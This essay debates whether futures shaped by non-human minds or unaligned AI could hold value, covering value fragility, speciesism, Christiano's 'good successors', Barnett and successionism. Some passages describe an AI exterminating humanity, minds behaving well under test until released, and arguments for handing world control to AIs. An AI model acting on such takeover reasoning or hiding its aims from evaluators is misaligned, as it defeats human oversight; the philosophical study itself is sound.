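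We usually argue with people about their values by looking for conflicts among them. Someone who says that all suffering matters but ignores the suffering of fish has to change one attitude or the other. This doesn't work on the baker, because it has only one final goal. Humans care about many things that do conflict, so a demand for coherence gives us more reason to change our values than it gives the baker. If valuing cheesecake is trivial, it must be for some reason other than incoherence.

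Street defends even Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. She imagines that he is just as indifferent when Tuesday comes, because if his attitude changed at midnight, his earlier and later selves would be in conflict. On Tuesdays he feels pain but stays calm, rather like a monk walking on hot coals, so he may not really suffer and no longer seems obviously irrational.

In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Chappell replies that this changes the example. If we locked Street's man in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. His preference may therefore depend on how the pain feels rather than on which day it is. To test this, Chappell offers him a choice between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and agony on a Tuesday, when a machine would make him believe it was Wednesday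 so that he couldn't detach himself. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he isn't indifferent to Tuesdays, and if he chooses the agony, he seems as irrational as before.

This is a good objection to Street's description of the man, but it is less effective against the baker, who would accept real agony for one more cake. Yet parents accept agony for their children, and we don't call them irrational. Calling the baker irrational assumes that a cake isn't worth the pain, which is the point in dispute.

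Street could also distinguish moral reasons from reasons overall. A commenter on the blog exapologist (2013) reads her as answering the Caligula case this way. We could then say Caligula's acts are immoral while admitting that he has no reason of his own to stop. Similarly, we could call the baker's life trivial by humane standards without implying that the baker has any reason to take up the violin.

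### From different goals to worthless futures

In "Value Is Fragile" (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail.

1. A mind can have almost any goal, as the orthogonality thesis holds, and few possible goals are much like ours.
2. Valuable things exist only because somebody who values them works to bring them about, so a powerful agent that doesn't value them won't produce them by accident.
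3. Human value has several parts, and losing just one of them may destroy nearly all the worth of the future.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Without it, goals that overlapped with half of what we value might produce a future half as good as ours. Yudkowsky supports it with examples. A mind that shared all our values except our dislike of repetition might replay its best experience forever. Another might enjoy the feeling of discovery without discovering anything, and a third might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

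He also doesn't expect all intelligent minds to get bored. An efficient planner would try different things only until it had a good enough idea of what worked best, and would then do that over and over. Humans want novelty for its own sake because of how we happened to evolve.

Yudkowsky says he would be happy with a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. But he thinks this open-mindedness is itself a human value, which a paperclip maximiser wouldn't share. This argument doesn't assume moral realism, since "worth" here means worth by human standards. The baker could argue in the same way that almost any change to the recipe would ruin the future.

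Some readers reject the third premise. One thinks octopus lives matter much less than human lives but more than paperclips. Evolution tends to produce animals with something like pleasure and pain, so the futures those animals shaped might be worth something. Another reader says that if intelligent octopuses built a civilisation with art and science after humans died out, it would contain nothing of value because no humans would be there to value it. A third would pay to bring that civilisation about if otherwise none would follow ours. The third reader's view is the most plausible, since we can value things that will exist after we are gone.

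Yudkowsky's own estimates in the comments allow for this objection. He thinks an evolved alien species would very probably have something like pleasure and pain, might get bored as we do, and probably wouldn't have a sense of humour. He gives even a paperclip maximiser a "medium" chance of having something like pleasure and pain. Many of the futures he calls worthless might therefore contain a great deal of welfare. To call BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE nearly worthless, he would have to say that the welfare of ten trillion happy minds counts for almost nothing without the other things humans value.

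In "An even deeper atheism", Joe Carlsmith reports Katja Grace's point that the changes in Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific. Removing consciousness is not a typical small change, so the examples don't show that most small changes would be disastrous.

The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has found is "extremal Goodhart". Suppose a café owner wants customers to enjoy themselves and judges this by how many cheesecakes the café sells. In an ordinary café, sales may track enjoyment quite well. But a machine that maximised cheesecakes across a galaxy would consider options no café owner ever has, and the ones with the most cheesecakes would probably have no customers. Once the correlation fails, we can't infer anything about enjoyment from the fact that a future has the most cheesecake possible, so we should expect that future to be no better than a random arrangement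 of matter. Carlsmith points out that this isn't a proof, because somebody still has to explain when and why the correlation would fail.

### An audience for the puppet shows

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, writes in "Cosmopolitan values don't come free" (2023) that he would count it as a win if the future were full of weird minds having their own sort of fun. He worries instead that nobody will be having any fun, and he explains this worry with two parables.

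In one parable, spacefaring humans meet the Ant Queen's Horde. The Horde's drones say they would love to kill the humans and lay eggs in their corpses, but will trade because the humans are too powerful. The humans ask whether the queen is conscious. She is, but the drones don't see why that matters. The humans had assumed that all conscious beings would respect each other, and the drones tell them that this respect is particular to humans.

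In the other parable, an engineer is pleased that an AI will probably have complicated values, because he values complexity too. The AI becomes superintelligent, kills everyone, including the children of alien civilisations, and fills galaxies with puppet shows in which vaguely human figures dance endlessly and never say the same thing twice. Nobody is watching, because the AI never had any feelings and has long since taken itself apart.

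The parables correct different mistakes. The Ant Queen is conscious but cares nothing for others, so we can't assume that a conscious mind will be kind. The puppet shows, which are complex but have no audience, illustrate that complexity isn't enough to make a future good. Soares compares this to an art gallery, whose value depends on whether anybody is there to enjoy the paintings. He says he is stating his position, not arguing for it, and the parables give no evidence about which futures are likely.

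BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE has an audience of ten trillion minds who enjoy what they make, so it is much better than the puppet shows by this standard. Soares might still regret that they have nothing better to enjoy. A pluralist who gives consciousness or enjoyment some weight of its own can also rank this world well above a lifeless one and below HUMAN.

The minds might not last, though, because they would have reason to replace themselves with unfeeling ovens if the ovens could make more cheesecake.

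### Whether other humans' values are alien too

If small differences in values ruin the future, we should also worry about the differences between humans' values. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky's examples of ruined futures include endless repetition of a perfect experience and life in an experience machine. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with each of these. If they still felt that way after careful thought, they would effectively be paperclip maximisers by Yudkowsky's standards.

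People with very different moral theories can agree about ordinary cases. Carlsmith borrows Scott Alexander's comparison to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city, then split up and end miles apart. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians both want to relieve pain, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss while negative utilitarians might empty it of life. Even two hedonists with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure might each regard the other's universe as a waste.

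One reply is that all humans would agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical claim that nobody has defended. Yudkowsky says that reality corrects false beliefs but does not correct goals in the same way, and this seems as true of humans as of machines. Our minds, like those Soares expects AIs to have, are a tangle of impulses that we try to reconcile as we go along.

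Taken to its limit, the argument implies that you should trust nobody else with the future, and not even your future self, since reading a book might change your values slightly. Carlsmith calls this distrust a "deeper atheism". He doesn't accept it, and he thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. But he thinks some of the assumptions behind "Value Is Fragile" lead toward it unless we modify them or add some fact about how alike humans are.

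A pluralist who uses fragility to reject the cheesecake worlds faces a problem, because ten billion humans won't all have the same list of goods. If a small difference in values is enough to ruin a world, HUMAN may be nearly worthless by the standards of most of the people in it. If a world that realises most of someone's values has most of the value it could have by their standards, HUMAN is still good, but the pleasure, knowledge and skill of cheesecake minds may then have some value too. A pluralist can still rank HUMAN well above BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE, but only by weighing the goods in each rather than by calling anything unlike us worthless.

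Carlsmith suggests that much of the problem comes from imagining that one agent will rule the universe and pursue its goal without limit. People already live with others whose values they don't share, partly because checks and balances stop anyone from gaining so much power. Sharing power isn't enough, since a universe divided between staple maximisers and drawing-pin maximisers might still be worthless. Agents with good values also need enough power to protect those values.

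A reader replies that powerful newcomers with different values needn't make our lives worse. If humans don't share one another's values, ordinary population growth also fills the world with people whose values differ from ours and reduces each person's share of power. Yet few of us would be better off, even in selfish terms, on an Earth of 800 million people than on one of eight billion. The reader admits that this might not hold if the newcomers were warlike or united against us. The argument also covers only how we would fare alongside them, so it doesn't address how good a future without us would be.

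### Taking our own side

We might instead admit that we are partial to humanity and deny that this needs further defence, as Bernard Williams does in "The Human Prejudice". According to the University of Oregon's description of his lecture, he says that critics who compare concern for humans as such to racism are themselves trying to project human attitudes onto the universe. Grau (2016) sets out and defends the argument in *A Sensible Speciesism?*.

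Williams thinks that nothing is important from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. Human beings matter more to us, and we needn't claim that they matter more in any absolute sense. Critics often say that moral status depends on being a person, with capacities such as reason or moral agency. Williams asks why those capacities should count. If the critic answers that we care about them, we also care about human beings. If the critic answers that the capacities are simply better, the critic seems to think that these capacities are, in Williams's phrase, "being cheered on by the universe".

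He then imagines wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without some of our cultural peculiarities, or without us. He thinks we could justifiably resist out of loyalty to our species, much as a people might resist absorption by a more powerful neighbour. Cheesecake minds could make a similar case by pointing out that their lives are at 90 and ours are at 80. We could accept those figures and still side with our own species.

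Critics of Williams call this attitude speciesism. Julian Savulescu (2010) argues that belonging to a species is only a matter of chromosomes or of who can breed with whom, so it is as arbitrary a basis for concern as race. He thinks we wouldn't care much if we discovered that half the people we know are made of silicon, which suggests that we never valued biology. Grau accepts this prediction but argues that we would still think of the silicon people as human, because the everyday idea of a human being has little to do with chromosomes. This answers the charge that the category is a biological technicality, but it doesn't show that loyalty to the category is justified, since racists also use everyday categories.

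Savulescu also objects that on Williams's view our reasons depend on what we happen to care about, so parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to. Grau answers that Williams allows deliberation and imagination to change what we care about, so indifferent parents may well have a reason they haven't yet recognised. This answer helps with most parents, but not with the baker, whose single goal is almost no basis for coming to care about anything else. Grau adds that if there are reasons independent of anyone's motives, as Savulescu believes, one of them might be a reason for humans to care especially about humans.

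Williams also attacks the idea of judging outcomes as an impartial observer who takes on everybody's suffering. He thinks such an observer would find the suffering unbearable and want to destroy the planet. Peter Singer (2009) and Savulescu reply that the observer would feel everyone's happiness too. A further problem is that an observer who took on everyone's desires in MIXED would not find cheesecake trivial, because 99.9% of the minds contributing those desires would want only cheesecake.

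In the alien case, Singer thinks that if a fair and well-informed judge concluded that only our removal could prevent much greater injustice and misery, we should overcome our loyalty to the species and agree. Savulescu says that people could resist out of self-interest. Grau considers this a change of subject, because Williams asked whether resistance could be morally justified. Savulescu also allows that we might have reason to create vastly superior beings instead of continuing the human line. Singer's answer is more consistent, but his judge is preventing misery, and it is less clear that we should give way just to make cheesecake minds ten points happier.

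### Keeping the future recognisably human

Erik Hoel, in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, treats humanness as a basic moral principle that needs no support from happiness or anything else. He proposes a "Shakespeare Test", which a future civilisation passes if it still reflects parts of Shakespeare's work and could still appreciate that work. He thinks a future would probably fail if it belonged to arrogant genetically engineered superhumans, to intelligent machines with no consciousness, or to a single group mind that had absorbed everyone. In the future he prefers, humans could settle the galaxy and even stop dying of old age while remaining recognisably human. He admits that this future might also contain racism, religious wars and another holocaust.

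The cheesecake minds would probably fail too. They could follow the plot of *Othello* and still find nothing in it that mattered more to them than baking.

Hoel also claims that our ethics doesn't apply to inhuman societies, any more than it applies to lions. This undermines his case, because if we can't judge such futures, we can't say they would be worse than a human one, yet he repeatedly calls them horrors. We also seem able to judge at least some features of them. For example, we can see that CHEESECAKE would be worse if its inhabitants were in agony, even if we don't enjoy cheesecake ourselves.

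One of his readers rejects the whole ideal, arguing that humanness has led to mass extinctions and a habit of ignoring distant disasters. The reader thinks we should edit out some of our instincts for the sake of humanity and the species we are wiping out, so the proposal uses some human values to argue against others.

Partiality to humans and value pluralism support the same verdict in the four worlds because only the humans there have humane values. The two views could disagree if we had to choose between a galaxy of octopuses who love music and one another and a galaxy of our own descendants who care only about cheesecake. A pluralist would choose the octopuses if both groups' lives went equally well. Someone loyal first to the human species might choose the descendants, but would then have to explain what they are loyal to, since these descendants lack humane values.

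## Whether to bring such minds into being

Neither the octopuses nor the cheesecake-loving descendants exist yet. If we choose the octopuses, the descendants will never exist, so none of them will be disappointed at missing the chance to live or be left wanting cheesecake.

As with the couple deciding whether to have a child, someone can oppose creating these minds and still give them full concern if they are created anyway. For example, a pluralist might want an empty galaxy to go to people who love music. If it goes to ten trillion cheesecake minds instead, the pluralist can still think we should help them when disease kills the cows they need for cheesecake.

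These questions are harder to keep apart on the total view. If a galaxy that could have held BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE stays empty, the sum is 9 × 10¹⁴ points lower, which on this view is as bad as taking 90 points from each of ten trillion existing minds. A supporter of the total view who thinks that taking points from existing minds is worse must appeal to a duty to existing beings that doesn't follow from the ranking of outcomes. Anyone who accepts the intuition of neutrality already treats the two cases differently.

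We would owe these minds concern once they exist, which is a reason to hesitate before creating them. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and being threatened by them. For example, if cheesecake minds want every dairy on Earth, it may be dangerous to leave them free and wrong to lock them up, and we can avoid both problems by not creating them.

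### Deserving sympathy and deserving control

In "When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?" (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asks which artificial minds we should be happy to leave the universe to. He calls an AI aligned with someone if it is trying to do what that person wants. An unaligned AI has its own aims, which could be good or bad. He is mostly concerned with what such an AI would do with the distant stars, rather than what would happen to people on Earth.

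He separates two properties that an AI might have, which *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* calls moral patienthood and moral desirability. A moral patient deserves our sympathy. A morally desirable AI has preferences that would be good to satisfy on a large scale, so it may deserve control of the future. An unfeeling machine that wanted to fill the galaxy with happy families would be morally desirable without being a moral patient. For a pluralist, a cheesecake mind is a moral patient but not morally desirable.

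Christiano worries that compassionate people who argue for caring about the welfare of AIs will, without noticing, also argue for letting AIs do whatever they like. An AI baker distressed by a collapsed cake deserves comfort, but its distress isn't a reason to give it control of the galaxy.

Many people feel that we should be happy for our artificial descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano thinks they are picturing AIs as children, and that it would be just as accurate to picture them as corporations. We might get an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and doing its equivalent of maximising profit, rather than young minds spreading through space and making their own strange art. The corporate comparison shows that people's happiness for these descendants is poor evidence that they would be good. It doesn't show that they would be worthless, because, as Christiano admits,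 neither comparison is close.

He also expects that people will be able to design AIs to arouse sympathy. The automated PepsiCo might be better than humans at seeming human, and anyone who doubted it might look like a moral monster. He acknowledges the opposite danger, that humans will treat deserving minds terribly. For both dangers, he recommends finding out what kind of minds we are making and being compassionate while we are unsure.

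### Which successors would merit a handover

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. This standard allows a successor to be somewhat worse than an aligned AI. Take the pluralist formula from earlier on which welfare can never be worth more than 100 points, and suppose the humane goods in HUMAN are worth 60. HUMAN then scores about 104 and BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE about 99.9. If extinction scores zero, a 90% chance of HUMAN is worth only 94, so this pluralist should hand over to the cheesecake minds rather than take the gamble, even though HUMAN is the better world. (This ignores any harm that the handover does to people alive today.)

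Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors. His first argument uses the golden rule. He wants to help people who can't repay him because he would want their help if their positions were reversed, and he feels much the same about aliens. We may have a similar relationship with the AIs we could build. We have all the power because we got here first, but if we insist on keeping it, we may go extinct or build something that nobody would be happy with. If the AIs were drawn from the same range of possible civilisations as we were, he would find this argument extremely compelling.

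Christiano's second argument is, as he says himself, much stranger. Suppose we simulate the Earth and let evolution run until it produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then show its members the real world and hand it over to them. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own home and get one in another's world. He thinks this would be much better for everyone than a 10% chance of extinction.

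Selfish civilisations could exploit the arrangement by accepting a new world without giving up their own. Christiano would therefore test the simulated civilisation first, and give it our world only if it would hand its own to a suitable successor rather than risk extinction. A civilisation that would hand its world to anyone should also fail, because giving it control amounts to giving control to whoever comes next. If one civilisation in ten passed, we would need about ten attempts. Christiano adds that we can't be sure we aren't inside such a test ourselves, in which case being willing to trust others might get us out of it.

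A civilisation of cheesecake minds would hand over its world only if it expected more cheesecake in return, so it should fail the test. But clever minds that suspected a test could behave well until they were released, and Christiano says the argument depends partly on how accurately the simulators can judge intentions. He also thinks this approach would be a hopelessly impractical way to build an AI. He sees good successors as a fallback, and would still prefer an aligned AI to an unaligned one that was probably good, because an aligned AI would let us go on thinking about what we want. If forced to guess, he would say that good successors might recover a quarter of the expected value we would lose by building unaligned AI, but that more thought could move this figure to zero or to over 90%.

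The main objection in the comments is that a good successor is simply one with good values. We can value someone's pleasure without enjoying the same things, but few people would want to leave the universe to a boring civilisation, or to one that aimed to suffer as much as possible. On this view, an unaligned AI would be morally valuable when its values were aligned with ours. Another reader replies that Christiano uses "aligned" more narrowly, to mean trying to do what someone wants. An assistant who buys you apples because it thinks you like them is aligned in this sense, even if you prefer oranges. A simulated civilisation could have excellent values without ever trying to do what we want.

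The objection seems right about what makes a successor good. Christiano can still argue that there may be more than one way to get such a successor, and that growing one might be easier than building one to follow our wishes. We would also have to decide how similar its values must be to ours. One commenter suggests asking whether you could imagine wanting what the successor wants if only inessential facts about you were different, but admits to not knowing how to say which facts are essential.

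Another commenter compares us to cavemen, who might think we had lost everything worth having because we have no caves or campfires, when we actually have better shelter and other ways to meet our friends. Some of our descendants' pursuits may likewise look pointless to us but be better ways of getting what we value. This defence doesn't apply to cheesecake minds, because they want only cheesecake.

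### Barnett's case for indifference

Matthew Barnett's 2024 essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that total utilitarians have no clear reason to prefer a future directed by human values. Alignment changes what AIs want, but on the total view it doesn't matter whose preferences are satisfied, and AIs will probably satisfy their own whether or not those match ours. On this view, the value of alignment is very uncertain and might be close to zero.

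Barnett accepts that alignment would matter if aligned AIs were more likely to be conscious or to create conscious beings, but he doubts both. A civilisation of paperclip maximisers might get conscious satisfaction from making paperclips, and he sees little difference in moral worth between an AI's desire for a paperclip and a man's desire for a luxury watch. He also thinks that consciousness arose separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was something like a flatworm, so any sophisticated mind may develop it easily. And since AIs learn largely from human writing, they may pick up human ideas about what is valuable and have less alien aims than a paperclip maximiser.

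Few humans are total utilitarians about creating conscious beings. We breed most of our animals to eat them, and we often want to leave wild land alone even when it could support more happy minds. An AI without these attitudes might do better by total utilitarian standards.

Barnett also mentions that his Twitter followers widely believe octopuses are conscious. This is even weaker evidence than his Twitter poll about paperclip maximisers, because we can't learn what octopuses feel from what his followers believe. The evolutionary argument therefore has to be judged without this support.

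Barnett grants that alignment is clearly valuable if we care about preserving the human species or about the people alive now. But people alive now might also gain a lot from creating powerful minds, which could make them rich and cure their diseases. Barnett cites a model by the economist Chad Jones in which it can be worth accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction if extra wealth loses its value only slowly as people get richer. If it loses its value quickly, the acceptable risk is much smaller, unless the new technology also lengthens lives. These benefits are a reason to create minds that are useful to us, whether or not those minds are happy.

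### What each would spend resources on

The strongest replies to Barnett concern what humans and unaligned AIs would do with their resources. One commenter argues that nearly all the value would come from agents deliberately trying to create good lives, because welfare could be far denser when produced on purpose than by accident. We supposed earlier that the best use of the available resources would produce 10¹⁷ points. If humans controlled those resources, devoted 1% of them to that use (perhaps hedonium) and wasted the rest, they would still produce 10¹⁵ points, slightly more than the whole of BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE.

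The total view ranks BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE far above HUMAN, but it may still oppose giving the galaxy to cheesecake minds, because HUMAN is only one of many worlds that humans could create, and an uncrowded one. The advantage of leaving the galaxy to humans disappears if they devote less than 0.9% of their resources to the best use, or if the alternative is a group of AIs that devote a larger share to it.

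Barnett replies that what we call consumption also satisfies preferences. If an AI makes itself ecstatic for selfish reasons, the total view counts its pleasure as much as if someone else had provided it out of kindness. The commenter answers that selfish agents won't bother to create many others, and that ten billion people can't turn a galaxy's worth of wealth into much more welfare. Barnett thinks this supports his view, because a small and very rich human population could easily contain less welfare than a huge population of poorer AIs. He is right that motives don't matter in themselves here, but the commenter's point is that selfishness could still affect how many minds exist and how efficiently they turn resources into welfare.

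In another commenter's toy model, there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. An AI that gives equal weight to each human set would give yours a weight of one in a thousand. If an unaligned AI gets its values at random from the full million, the expected weight on yours is one in a million. Barnett asks whether we should be equally worried about the next generation of humans, since its values may also differ from ours and utilitarianism barely existed five hundred years ago. The commenter answers that we share much more background with future humans than with an unaligned AI.

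Barnett denies the toy model's assumption that an unaligned AI's values would be random, so the commenter also explains why some humans become utilitarians. Humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and AIs may have neither. In the usual method of training, a separate process adjusts the AI according to a score that the AI never receives, so it is unclear whether the AI experiences anything like a reward. In animals, the same brain has to do both the learning and the acting, which may be why evolution gave them pleasure and pain. Barnett points out that people on the autism spectrum, who tend to share others' emotions less, seem more often to be explicit utilitarians, but this anecdote about humans is weak evidence about machines.

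Barnett's argument gives us more reason to think we don't know which future is better than to think the two are about equally good. If unaligned AIs might produce either a hundred times as much welfare as humans or none, a total utilitarian should care very much which of these would happen.

### Whether happiness lasts if nobody wants it

In *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares apply an argument from "Value Is Fragile" to consciousness and happiness. They doubt that either will last unless something wants it to. They guess that consciousness isn't needed for efficient thinking. Deep Blue, the chess computer, wouldn't have played better if pleasure and pain, rather than its chance of winning, had guided its moves. A conscious AI might even remove its own consciousness if it didn't value being conscious and could think more efficiently without it.

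They put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at well under 50%, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences lower still, though they say they made these numbers up. Their main evidence is that as people have come to understand how thinking works, they have usually found more ways to do it. For example, some enthusiasts once wrongly insisted that the only realistic way to build AI was to copy a human brain neuron by neuron. This is a reason to doubt that intelligence requires feeling. But the particular minds we build might still have feelings, and Barnett's octopuses are some evidence that feeling can arise without anyone aiming for it.

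Christiano makes a related point in the comments on his essay. If an AI wants many of some object to exist, and the objects turn out to be conscious and happy, he still doesn't expect much value, because nobody is trying to make their experiences good. The cheesecake minds in BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE are happy only because we stipulated it. Somebody deciding whether to create them would have to ask whether they would stay happy.

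On the total view, even a small chance that cheesecake minds would stay conscious and happy could be enough to favor creating them over humans. Suppose they would otherwise replace themselves with unfeeling ovens almost immediately. BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE has 1,125 times as much welfare as HUMAN, so gambling on it has a higher expected total than a certainty of HUMAN if that chance is at least 1 in 1,125. A pluralist who already prefers HUMAN doesn't need to predict that the cheesecake minds would replace themselves to justify that preference.

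Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a galaxy of tiny brains in constant, maximum pleasure would be a tragedy compared with what the future could have been. This is a claim about value, so no discovery about consciousness would settle it. If experiments somehow showed that unaligned AIs would be just like the inhabitants of BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE, a total utilitarian who had worried about empty galaxies would have much less reason to worry. Yudkowsky and Soares would still want people who care about one another and do more complicated things than enjoy themselves, though they don't mind whether those people have two eyes or five.

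Some disputes about whether a mind would be satisfied also turn out to be about value. *Morally valuable post-human futures?* describes an electrical switch with one position labelled "pleasure" and the other "pain". Few people would care which way it was set, so meeting a goal can't be enough to make a life good. A commenter objects that a species without humour or friendship might wrongly dismiss ours in the same way. The author denies that anyone could prove such a species wrong. The switch feels nothing, so we can accept the point about it without dismissing a mind that delights in cheesecake.

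### What a worthy successor would be like

In 2015, according to Business Insider, Larry Page of Google called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander says he could take either side, depending on what the digital life was like. He could accept robots who made art he couldn't understand, argued about politics and remembered humans fondly, but he would consider an unconscious cloud of machines making paperclips a catastrophe.

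He hopes Page's side is thinking about what the successors would be like. He would want them to be conscious, and he would be more willing to accept them if they were clearly separate individuals rather than one hive mind. He would also want them to have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Any goal gives a mind some reason to study physics, but he suspects that music is a by-product of how human brains work and could easily disappear from a mind built for a single purpose.

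Cheesecake minds are conscious and there are trillions of them, so they meet the first two conditions. They do science only when it helps with baking, and they have no art unless making cheesecake counts as art. Alexander doesn't say how much each condition matters, so someone could welcome BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE if they mainly fear a universe without consciousness, but not if they mainly fear one without music.

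Some people hope we won't have to choose, because humans will merge with AIs. Alexander doubts it. We could have implanted swords in people's arms, but we never wanted to. In chess, teams of humans and computers beat computers alone for about ten years, but now the human adds nothing. Merging with a cheesecake mind would be even harder, because a human who came to want only cheesecake would have been replaced in every way that matters to a pluralist.

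Even if the successors met every condition, Alexander would object to their replacing us by force. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill us and take the Earth. The aliens are more advanced than we are and have hopes and dreams of their own, but he thinks even Page would want us to fight back. He appeals to rights to life, liberty and property, not to any claim that humans are better. This is an objection to killing us, so it doesn't apply to creating cheesecake minds in an unused galaxy, and the same rights would protect those minds from us.

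### Defenders and critics of succession

People who think that AIs should eventually take over from humanity are sometimes called successionists. Some of them would hand over only to AIs that meet certain conditions. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that AIs should make most important decisions, because they could be wiser, kinder and faster than we are. But the handoff should happen only after we have good evidence that the AIs aren't hiding other aims, and after they have proved themselves on smaller decisions. They should also be good at philosophy and willing to change their values in response to arguments. Cheesecake minds would fail this last condition, since they would never give up cheesecake for a better goal.

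These AIs would act on objective moral truths if there are any, and otherwise look for a compromise between the theories that humans would hold after careful thought. In Bentham's Bulldog's example, the compromise is a parliament that gives half of the votes to the total view, 30% to a person-affecting view and 20% to a critical-level view. This parliament might well create cheesecake minds. Given the choice between BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE and an empty galaxy, the total view favours creating the minds, the critical-level view does too if its level is below 90, and the person-affecting view gives no reason against it. The parliament would probably look for something even more efficient first, but none of the three views would favour music. Handing the decision to wise AIs therefore doesn't rule out a cheesecake future, and a pluralist would want pluralism to have a share of the votes before agreeing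 to it.

Bentham's Bulldog expects some people to find the AIs' conclusions alien, and suggests that humans could keep the solar system and a generous share of other resources while the AIs decide what to do with the rest. Human values will change a great deal over millions of years anyway, so we can't assume that a future without a handover would suit us any better. This is a fair point against people who compare a handover with keeping today's values forever. But it is hard to see how we would check the AIs' philosophy. If they recommended filling a galaxy with cheesecake, people would disagree about whether the AIs had discovered something or reasoned badly.

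*Why I am not a successionist* rejects replacing humanity without claiming that humans have more value than their successors would. Its author wouldn't sterilise or kill members of her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she feels the same about humanity. A commenter replies that he also has an inborn urge to hurt people who oppose him, and he works hard to suppress it. Attachment to our own kind does much less damage than that urge, but the commenter is right that it isn't justified just because it is inborn.

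The essay does accept very gradual change, as long as each generation produces and endorses the next. But suppose every generation cares slightly more about cheesecake and slightly less about everything else, and parents are always happy with how their children turn out. After enough generations, only cheesecake minds are left. This outcome might meet the essay's condition, since no generation has replaced another against its will. To object, we would have to require that people today could also endorse the final result, or admit that we care about what our descendants' lives contain as well as about descent.

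Succession also needn't be total. One defender, in a comment on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, compares the future to forests. He would be delighted if an improved forest existed somewhere, and would let it replace some poorer ones, but he wouldn't want it to replace them all, because he values variety. Someone who values variety this way might welcome one galaxy of cheesecake minds but oppose a second.

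*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that successionist ideas may spread because they relieve distress. The painful thought that AI might end humanity is easier to bear if you can see that outcome as desirable or heroic. This may explain why some people hold these ideas, but it isn't evidence that the ideas are false.

### Waiting before creating them

Whatever we believe about value, we are very unsure what these minds would be like, and wrongly holding back would be easier to correct than wrongly creating them. We can still create cheesecake minds if we later learn that they would be wonderful, but if we create ten trillion and regret it, we can't simply switch them off, because they will have lives of their own.

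Barnett objects that people who talk about keeping options open usually mean keeping them open for humans, which assumes that human values should determine the outcome. He adds that delaying advanced AI isn't neutral, because people alive now will die waiting for medicines it might have invented. This is a serious objection to delaying useful AI, but it applies to delaying cheesecake minds only if we need them to invent the medicines.

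Waiting does shrink the part of the universe we can reach, by about one galaxy a year according to one commenter on succession. If we could otherwise affect 20 billion galaxies, as Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate, we would lose one in every 20 million by spending a thousand years on thought.

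## Whether to impose humane values on minds that already exist

In MIXED, ten trillion cheesecake minds already share a galaxy with ten billion humans, so it is too late to wait. Humans who want more music and friendship could rewrite the cheesecake minds, try to persuade them, limit their growth, leave them alone, divide the resources with them, or blend the two sets of values. The table compares these options, assuming for now that humans are powerful enough to choose any of them.

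| Option | Total view | Average view | Pluralist views | What rights and consent add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite them | Yes, if their welfare rises | Yes, if their welfare rises | Perhaps, if the new minds would have humane goods | A strong objection, since they would refuse |
| Persuade them | Yes, if their welfare rises | Yes, if their welfare rises | Yes, if it can work | No objection to honest argument |
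| Limit their growth | No, if the extra lives are good and cost others less | Yes at a welfare of 10, no at 90 | Often, to leave room for humane goods | Only limits we would accept for ourselves |
| Leave them alone | Only if nothing else adds more welfare | Only if nothing else raises the average | Yes, if humane goods are safe elsewhere | The default |
| Divide the resources | Most to whoever gets most welfare from them | The same, for a fixed population | A secure share for humane goods | Respect for what each side already owns |
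| Blend the values | Yes, if everyone ends up happier | Yes, if everyone ends up happier | Depends what the blend leaves out | Both sides must agree |

On the total and average views, a mind's values don't matter in themselves. If giving the minds in CHEESECAKE humane values raised each one's welfare from 10 to 80, total welfare would rise by 7 × 10¹⁴. In BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE the same change would lower each mind's welfare from 90 to 80, so these views would favor giving the humans the bakers' values instead. Only a pluralist has a reason to spread humane values among minds that are already happier than we are.

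### Whether rewriting helps a mind or ends it

Suppose a baker in CHEESECAKE is halfway through its life, with 5 points of welfare so far and 5 to come. One night we rewrite it, and it wakes up loving music and its colleagues. The second half of its life will now contain 40 points.

If this is still the same mind, the value of its life has risen from 10 points to 45. If the baker ceased to exist that night, it lost 5 points, and a newcomer with its memories will get 40. On the total view, the gain is 35 points either way. The change is also an improvement on the average view, though a smaller one if there are now two lives, at 5 and 40, instead of one at 45. On a person-affecting view, the change is a benefit of 35 points to the baker if it survived, but if it didn't, the change is a loss of 5 that the newcomer's 40 points do not offset.

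The rewritten mind would remember the dairies and still know its chemistry, so if memory and skill are enough for survival, the baker survives. But a woman who loses her taste for chess still cares about nearly everything else she did before, whereas the rewritten mind would care about nothing the baker valued for its own sake and would soon drop most of the baker's plans. Parfit thought that what matters in survival comes in degrees and includes lasting intentions and character as well as memory. By that standard the baker survives only in part, and it is not obvious that replacing half of a person benefits them.

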